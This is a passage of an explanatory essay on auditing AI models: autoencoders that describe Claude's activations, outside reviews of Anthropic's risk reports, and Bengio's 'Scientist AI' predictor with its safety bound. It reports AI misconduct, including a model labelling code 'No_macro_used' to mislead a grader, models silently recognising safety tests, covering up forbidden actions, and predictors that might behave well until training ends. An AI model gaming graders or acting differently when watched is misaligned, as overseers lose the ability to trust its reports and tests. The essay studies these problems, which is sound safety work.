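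This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. A verbaliser that has never seen activations writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus 4.5 to read the beginning of a text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. They admit this request "deliberately leads the witness". When a description reads like a train of thought, that is partly because the verbaliser's first examples had that style.

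### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Suppose a model's activations represent a user as Russian. The verbaliser could write "the user is Russian", but other descriptions might work just as well. It could write "heron", if the reconstructor had learned to treat that word as a code for Russians. It could copy out the user's message and let the reconstructor process it again. Or it could write "the user is a Russian called Ivan", and the invented name would not make the reconstruction worse if the reconstructor ignored it.

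The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might draw a conclusion from the activations that the audited model never drew, and describe it as part of that model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility.

They found little sign of a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, whereas a code that depended on exact wording would probably have stopped working. But in some early experiments without the Opus 4.5 summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The verbaliser sometimes quotes whole sentences, but it can't copy out everything because many of the texts are longer than its 500 tokens.

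The descriptions often contain invented details. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The researchers had another model check the descriptions' claims against the original texts. It found a substantial rate of false claims, and the rate did not fall during training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

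All of these checks concern what was in the text, which anyone can look up, but there is no way to look up what a model's activations represent. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not call even a wildly implausible description false. For example, if the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the activations might conceivably have something to do with dogs.

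A better check is to change what a description says and see whether the model's output changes to match. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

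new activations = original activations + strength × (edited reconstruction − original reconstruction).

At a high enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were barely coherent. Still, the description had identified something that affected the next line before the model wrote it. Descriptions of activations didn't help with Karvonen and colleagues' counterfactual questions, which were a harder test.

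### Two odd behaviours in Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that probably wasn't the reason. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

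The auditors guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The auditors searched the training data and found such examples. They used the descriptions only to decide where to look, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting them.

In the other case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Someone who saw only the conversation might have suspected deceit.

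The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had used that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead anyone. To check whether the model had worked out 491 beforehand, they used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the sum, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's 492 did.

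The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the claim about planning, which rests on the descriptions alone. An auditor without the weights could have learned something similar by giving the model sums too hard to do without the tool and checking whether it reported the tool's wrong answers.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. The auditors test whether it will use the affair to blackmail him. A model that refuses because it has recognised a test might act differently in a real office. Claude models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without writing it down.

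In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each one. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of two researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one.

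The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives some of the individual rates. Assuming every description has the same independent chance of referring to a test, the last column of the table shows what that chance would have to be to produce each rate.

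| Transcripts | Counted as aware | Single descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% | 6 in 1,000 |
| Test for destructive actions while programming | 16% | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| Programming sessions inside Anthropic | 4% | 0.8 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% | under 0.2 in 1,000 |

A few stray descriptions can therefore produce a high percentage. On the same assumption, reading 500 tokens of each response instead of 50 would raise the rate from 26% to 95% for the programming problems and from 4% to 34% for Anthropic's own sessions. The real increases would probably be smaller, because references to a test are likely to cluster in certain transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one-in-50 threshold arbitrary and say that the rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but not for measuring how strongly the model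 "believes" it is being evaluated.

The 4% is also uncertain. It comes from two transcripts out of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate level of background noise. Some of the ten evaluations above 5% may not differ from that background, though rates of 16% and 26% probably do.

The comparisons mostly came out as one would expect if the tool were detecting something real. On six evaluations, steering the model towards its internal representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. On eleven evaluations, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts to sound more natural, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The rates stayed the same or fell, although several differences were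 within the noise.

In the blackmail test, the model's own text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions of its internal states did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 usually missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions taken right next to an explicit mention didn't refer to it. A low rate of descriptions that mention a test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised one.

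For programming problems, there is also some doubt about what the model has recognised. In one description counted as showing awareness, the input was "consistent with swebench task format". SWE-bench is a public benchmark, and a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without representing that anyone is checking its conduct. The blackmail description is much closer to what a safety auditor worries about.

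Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might have worked too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their tool because the question could prompt the model to detect clues it had missed the first time, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the tool's descriptions are more accurate than the model's answers would be. This is the elicitation confounder that Zhong and colleagues described.

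We also can't conclude from the rates that Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it had recognised the tests. To find out, an auditor could suppress the model's representation of being tested, which she can't do by querying it, and see how it behaves. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and later ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls this kind of steering "just really useful" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

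### A misleading label in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found an apparent case of concealment. During training, the model was told to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was a trick to mislead the task's grader. The model's written output did not mention a grader.

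Anyone who read the script carefully could have seen that the label was false. The descriptions add a reason for it. That reason matters to an auditor because a careless mistake would call for better programming, whereas an attempt to fool the grader might carry over to quite different tasks. But nobody can check the reason against the text.

An experiment on Opus 4.6 offers indirect support. Researchers asked the model for a random odd number after giving it a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its internal states did. The researchers then edited those descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty. When they steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers more often. Random changes of the same kind had less effect. So descriptions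 of a reward can correspond to something that affects a model's output. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and seemed not to occur at all in the public version of Opus 4.6.

### The planted objective without the training data

The researchers also tried their tool on a model whose hidden behavior was already known, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models' mistakes. The teams that audited it successfully in 2025 had all relied on finding the invented documents in its training data. This time the auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in some runs it had no access to that data.

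Agents that had the autoencoder but not the data identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Anthropic reports that agents with neither succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, generated descriptions for the whole reply and found one that attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases".

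This partly answers the objection that interpretability tools had only worked as an indirect way of searching the training data. The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text that contained none of the invented documents. But its two halves began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents, and the researchers think that training the autoencoder brought out what the model had learned from them. A developer auditing a real model could also start from copies of it, but this might not help with an objective that no document had described.

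Hindsight also helped the researchers choose which layer to read. They used activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward models' mistakes there. Output from autoencoders trained on a later layer often included references to individual quirks but never to reward models. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also widened the marking rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but can only have helped the agents that had such evidence.

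When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it didn't help. The autoencoder also didn't help them find significantly more of the model's quirks. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to the objective behind it.

### How far to rely on internal evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027. Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception, and that developers should treat it as one layer of defence among several.

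The evidence from Opus 4.6 fits Nanda's view better. The autoencoder suggested a cause for the Russian replies that the auditors could confirm, and it is hard to think of a question to the model that would have given them the same hint. But the autoencoder can miss a suspicion that the model has written out in plain English, so it can't certify that a model has no hidden aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information in a model's activations may be impossible for any verbaliser to put into words, such as a planted trigger that other white-box methods can detect.

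The amount of computation required also limits the method. It generates up to 500 tokens about each token it reads, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating up to five million. The researchers say that covering longer transcripts in full is impractical, and real audits involve many long transcripts.

Both men's teams have since changed what they work on. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress by experiment. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to break neural networks into understandable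 parts and explain how the parts work together. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour not mentioned in their outputs and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

One reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know why a model acted as it did, and they need answers before anyone has a complete theory of neural networks.

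Another reason to read internal states is that an easier source of evidence, the model's written reasoning, may be becoming less useful. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble, usually with the help of other models. This requires no access to activations, but it can reveal only what the model writes down. A model's *monitorability* is how well this check works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

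This makes white-box monitoring more urgent but no more accurate. A developer that used to catch a certain kind of cheating by reading the model's reasoning may have to rely on descriptions of activations that contain invented details. But the two sources can fail in different ways, as they did in the blackmail test, so a developer that uses both should miss less than one that uses either alone.

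Some researchers think the field is giving up on full understanding too soon. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, claimed that most individual units in large language models can already be understood. In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, he counted each unit's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that roughly 90% of units had one main job. This contradicts the common belief that single units usually respond to many unrelated things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the work in *I Can See Everything* (2026). They ranged from comparisons with the field's most famous papers to interpretability researchers calling it "fine". Mowshowitz thinks the work is solid but doesn't show that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Even with a correct label for every unit, an auditor would still have to work out how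 huge numbers of units combine to produce one answer.

### Who checks the developer's evidence

Anthropic carried out both audits on its own models, and outsiders have had limited ways to check its conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, along with other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

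In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader assessment covering newer models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company argues in part that its alignment assessment would probably have revealed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which weakens this argument because a model that recognises a test may behave well during it.

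METR's review of this part of the assessment appeared on 20 October. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), summarized it as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. With only the report to work from, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but it couldn't discover unreported problems with the tests or examine a model's activations itself.

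METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has promised independent evaluators much more access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems could deceive their developers, will examine the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

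## A predictor designed to have no goals

Anthropic's auditors were looking for aims that a model might have picked up in training. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to train a model that is unlikely to pick up any. It would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

Rewarding a model only for correct predictions may not guarantee that it is safe. When a prediction can influence the event it is about, the model may have more than one correct prediction to choose from.

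### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose that a widely trusted model publishes the chance of a run on a certain bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. In this invented example, depositors stay calm if the published figure is below 50%, and the chance of a run is then 2%. If the figure is 50% or higher they panic, and the chance is 95%. The model would be right if it published 2%, and also right if it published 95%. Both figures are *fixed points*, which means that

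published chance = chance of a run once people have seen that figure.

An auditor who compared many such forecasts with the outcomes would find either policy perfectly accurate, so she couldn't tell from the comparison why the model published one figure rather than the other.

If training rewards the model for how its published forecasts turn out, the reward may decide. When an event has probability p, a forecast of q has an expected squared error of

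p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q².

The error is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast, so the forecast that keeps people calm gets the higher reward. But if panic made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an error of 0.0099, and the forecast that caused the run would get the higher reward because the run was easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

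An inaccurate forecast can score best when the forecast affects the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines scoring rules that reward honesty as long as the forecast has no such effect. It proves that for every such rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the probability it brings about, even though exactly one fixed point exists.

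For instance, suppose the chance of a run is 5% plus nine-tenths of the published figure. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 50%, and its expected squared error is 0.25. Publishing 0% lowers the chance to 5%, and publishing 100% raises it to 95%. Both forecasts are false, but each has an expected squared error of only 0.05, much better than the true forecast.

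The same paper shows that several common ways of training a predictor lead to fixed points or close to them. Reaching a fixed point would rule out the false forecasts but wouldn't determine whether the predictor forecasts 2% or 95%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes putting predictors in a zero-sum competition. A run that made forecasting easier for every competitor would then give none of them an advantage.

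### How a predictor could acquire an aim

Predicting goals is different from having them. A model can predict that a chess player will try to capture the queen without favouring either player in its outputs. But researchers have described several ways a predictor's outputs might come to serve a goal.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes how a predictor with no goals of its own could still produce harmful output. Suppose someone asks a language model to continue a research paper dated ten years in the future. To predict the text well, the model has to estimate who would be writing such papers by then. If the most likely author is a powerful AI with harmful aims, an accurate continuation is what that AI would write. A person who relies on the output may then be following a harmful AI's advice.

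In 2016, Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility, now known as the *malign prior*. A Bayesian predictor begins by giving every hypothesis a weight, called its prior probability, and then increases the weights of those that predict the data well. A common choice is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra bit of length. Some short programs might describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that somebody is using their universe as a hypothesis. They could then make the hypothesis give correct predictions until an important decision depended on them, and false ones after that.

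The malign program would have 1/1,024 of the honest program's weight if it were ten bits longer than the honest one, and 1,024 times the honest program's weight if it were ten bits shorter. More data wouldn't change this ratio as long as both programs predicted the data equally well. This argument is about an idealised predictor that nobody could run, so it is unclear how much it matters for real networks.

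*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, raises a more practical worry. Training might produce a network that searches for ways to reach some goal. Such a network could predict accurately because accurate predictions keep it in use, then give a false prediction when that would serve its goal better. Until then, its accuracy would not distinguish it from a network that always gives its best prediction.

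### What the Scientist AI would do

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI, a system meant to understand the world rather than act in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the formal argument for its safety.

The system's central component is a network that takes a statement and returns a probability. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Its training target is the Bayesian *posterior*, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a given prior and a fixed set of data. A predictor is *disinterested* if its training never rewards it for its predictions' effects on the world.

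People write to persuade, flatter and threaten as well as to inform, and a network trained to continue their text may learn to do the same. The Scientist AI's developers would therefore rewrite the training data. They would record measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that a particular source said at a particular time. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards.

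The predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it. Suppose that half of all products are safe, and that companies call their products safe 99% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. These figures are invented. A model that imitates companies will say "safe" 94.5% of the time. A predictor that treats the company's claim as evidence will put the chance that the product is safe at

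0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%.

**Training without consequences.** The predictor learns only from the fixed data. Nobody may reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, or choose between versions based on how their forecasts turned out in use. The developers can add those outcomes to the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary records.

For the bank, the predictor would be trained to estimate the chance of a run *if* the published figure were 10%, 60%, or any other number. The correct answer is 2% for every figure below 50% and 95% for the rest, so the predictor has nothing to choose. Ordinary program code around the predictor, called the *scaffold*, then looks for figures that would remain true once published. It finds 2% and 95% and picks one by a written rule, such as preferring the figure with less predicted harm. This is a good solution to the bank problem because people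 can read the rule and object to it.

This approach depends on correct answers about announcements that nobody made. The bank's depositors see at most one figure each day, so the data can't show directly how they would have reacted to another. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call ensuring the accuracy of such answers an "open problem". The 2025 proposal suggests instead having the system forecast what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. That removes the influence, but the forecast may be wrong for the real world, where people do see it.

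**The explainer.** A second network proposes statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch that might interrupt an essential service. The explainer could propose the statement "the service relies on the code that the patch removes". If the predictor gives this a 30% chance, and puts the chance of an interruption at 80% if it is true and 5% if it is false, the answer is

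0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5%.

These numbers are invented too. The answer is calculated from the explanation, so the explanation isn't post hoc. An engineer who knows that the service doesn't use the old code can correct the 30%, but she can't see why the network produced that number. The predictor can also answer without the explainer, in which case it is a prediction-only model.

As a guardrail, before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that giving the user the first estimate would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

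The formal paper measures the increase in log-odds, the scale that the pneumonia and stroke models used for their scores. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase would be

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 3.75.

The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency. Because the same predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm, a predictor that understated the harm could pass its own check.

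### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues therefore try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both definitions rely on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior.

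- **R_shell** describes networks before training, when their weights are random. In each band, some share of these networks is dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band.
- **C_bad** describes what training does to those shares. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band, at any point in the process.

The table shows invented values for three bands.

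| Training loss | Dangerous share of random networks | Training multiplies it by | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 1 in a billion |
| Medium | 1 in a billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Low | 1 in 5 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 5 million |

Here R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, so the bound is one in a million. If training always ended in the low band, the actual probability would be one in five million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share with the worst multiplier, which come from different bands.

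The proof takes a few lines. After training, no band's dangerous share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't either. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of C_bad or R_shell. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which every probability already satisfies.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. The predictor would have to approve about 100 harmful replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake were made by 1% of the predictors in a band, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

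They argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards harmful effects. Training could increase the share of dangerous predictors only if those predictors happened to share another trait that training favours.

### Why the numbers are hard to trust

Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity is "directly computable in practice", and they haven't measured either. They call the chatbot figure illustrative. The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent.

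Independence between mistakes is a poor assumption, because a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question. When Liu and Yang planted flaws in stroke models, a single added term changed the predictions for a whole group of patients. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it rate every reply of a certain kind as harmless, it could make all 10,000 mistakes at once, and R_shell would then be at least one in a million. According to an appendix to the formal paper, dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors were of a kind that barely affect training loss.

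Researchers can't easily estimate R_shell by sampling, either, because the bands that matter most contain accurate predictors, and random networks are almost never accurate. A network that guessed at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions would have less than a one in 10^150 chance of getting at least 900 right.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. For C_bad, they suggest choosing a harmless property to stand in for danger and checking whether gradients, or anything else that guides training, can identify the networks that have it.

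The promise that training never rewards consequences is also hard to check from outside. Formally, training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only in which of two equally likely futures they favour. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" at every position below it, including −3 and 3. Under the symmetry between up and down, a predictor that forecasts "up" at −3 must forecast "down" at 3, so it can't steer the number towards 5 this way.

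But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper also requires only the training process to be symmetric, not every predictor it produces, because imperfect predictors make lopsided errors. It describes this requirement as difficult to test or certify from black-box behaviour.

The guardrail also doesn't limit the risk that builds up over many answers. Suppose it allows any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds of harm. If 1,000 answers each added just under that amount, and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, turning a risk of one in a million into a risk of about 2%. The paper therefore lists the safety of the whole series of answers as an additional assumption, needed even with an ideal predictor.

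### What the guarantee leaves out

The data-marking step does not exist yet, and the formal paper states what it must achieve without giving a finished method. A system that processes much of the internet would have to decide billions of times whether a sentence reports a measurement or somebody's claim about one. The paper's default of treating doubtful cases as claims is sensible, but it reduces the amount of certain knowledge to learn from.

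The theorem also measures danger by the harm the ideal posterior predicts, not the harm that would occur. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve something dangerous. The guarantee doesn't cover such mistakes, misuse of the predictor by people, deliberate attacks on its inputs, or interactions among several predictors.

The most important limit of the 2026 theorem may be that it covers only the predictor, not agents built on it. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI used to be that customers want agents and it isn't one. Bengio has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The scaffold would supply the agent's goal and its ability to act on it. People could at least read the goal there, but the theorem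 doesn't limit the harm the agent might do in pursuing it.

In response to the malign prior, Bengio and colleagues say that if a hypothesis about a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could discover this by asking for explanations. They add that a predictor that forecast harm from such an agent would estimate a high risk, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

This works if the hypothesis openly describes a harmful agent in our world. But in Christiano's scenario, the malicious beings choose the hypothesis's predictions, and they could choose a low estimate of harm. The ideal posterior would then be misleading, and the theorem could not be used to detect this because it takes that posterior as the standard of safety. The paper guards against this by assuming that the prior is neutral, which is the point in dispute.

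### Knowledge that the model does not report

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. To predict the camera's picture, the model has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations. If the model's owners then ask whether the diamond is still there, its answer could reflect the theft, or it could match what a person watching the screen would believe.

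The two ways of answering give the same answer whenever people can check it, so training on checked answers rewards both equally. If the model learned the second way, it would say yes to everyone the thief had fooled.

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with the marked data. Since the records distinguish "the guard said the diamond is there" from "the diamond is there", people can ask whether the diamond is there in the form reserved for facts. The predictor has had to estimate the truth of such statements to explain what people said. The explainer must also output the claims behind an answer, and training penalises a set of claims whose probabilities are inconsistent. A predictor that output that no theft happened would have to give consistent answers about the alarm, the broken lock and the thief's later spending.

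This makes lying harder, at least about things that leave many traces. But the authors concede that information that can't be put into words could stay inside the network without passing through the explainer. The network's weights could then carry out a search for some goal while the explainer produced sensible reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related limit in their tool for turning activations into English, whose descriptions never captured everything.

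The authors reply that they don't need to solve the whole problem, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a coordinated series of wrong answers about harm, and the bound covers predictors that give such answers. The argument is valid, but it makes the safety of anything the explainer misses depend on two numbers that nobody has measured.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, describes the hope more simply, as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. For a guardrail, though, withholding knowledge can have the same result as lying. If the predictor has information about a danger but leaves it out of its estimate, the scaffold still releases the answer.

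### Critics and prototypes

Others have doubted the plan as a whole. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the plan will run into the same alignment failures as AI agents and fall short in both practice and theory. The post appeared before the formal paper, so it doesn't address the bound. Wiblin also reports criticisms that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper, and that it may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

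Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that honesty would bring safety, and that developers can get honesty by changing the training objective and how they process the data. If so, the Scientist AI could use much of the same technology as existing models. The objection about timing would still be serious, because the formal paper says the predictor should not start from an existing language model. It would have to be trained from random weights, on data that someone had first marked.

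A trained predictor would help settle some of these disagreements, but LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from one. Its research page listed none in late November 2026, though the page was incomplete, since it also omitted the formal paper. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment in which an ordinary language model is trained further on marked data. This could show whether the marking makes answers more honest. It would provide little evidence about the bound, because a network that has already learned to imitate people is a very different starting point from random weights.

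LawZero has published an experiment in which researchers disturbed an ordinary language model's activations while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb activations in a similar way, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such disturbances to recognise that it is being trained. A predictor with a hidden goal could use the same ability to behave well until training ended.

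### Auditing a disinterested predictor

The design changes what an auditor has to examine, because the case for the predictor's safety depends on how its developers trained it. She would first need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, including the training code, the history of discarded versions and the reasons for discarding them. If a company kept whichever version its customers liked best, it would have broken the rule against rewarding consequences, and querying the final model would not reliably reveal this.

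She would also need to check the marked data. If she inspected 3,000 random records and found every one correctly marked, she could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. A data set of a billion records could still contain nearly a million errors. Scattered errors might do little damage, but if they came from one persuasive source, the predictor could learn its claims as facts. Besides taking a random sample, she should therefore search the sources that would gain most from being believed.

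Queries would be more useful with this predictor than with a chatbot, because the predictor returns probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. An auditor can check whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%, whether translating a question changes the answer, and whether "the company says it is safe" gets a different answer from "it is safe". The paper recommends several tests like these. A predictor that passed them would be giving consistent answers, but it could still be consistently wrong about one kind of harm.

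To look for that, the auditor would need estimates of harm from a source other than the predictor, such as a separately built model or human experts. She would also need access to the activations, since the explainer outputs only what can be put into words. The available tools for reading activations miss a great deal, as the audits of planted objectives showed.

Then there is the question of what the developer does when a predictor fails. If it discards that predictor and trains another from scratch, the audit becomes a way of selecting predictors, and it favours dangerous ones that can pass. The effect has a limit:

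dangerous share of those that pass ≤ dangerous share before the audit / share that pass.

If half of all predictors pass the audit, the share that are dangerous can be at most twice as high among those that pass as among all predictors. If the developer keeps trying until one passes, and only one in 1,000 does, the share could be up to 1,000 times as high. A developer should therefore report how many predictors failed before the one it released. It should also keep the audit's results out of training, or the predictor could learn to satisfy the auditor.

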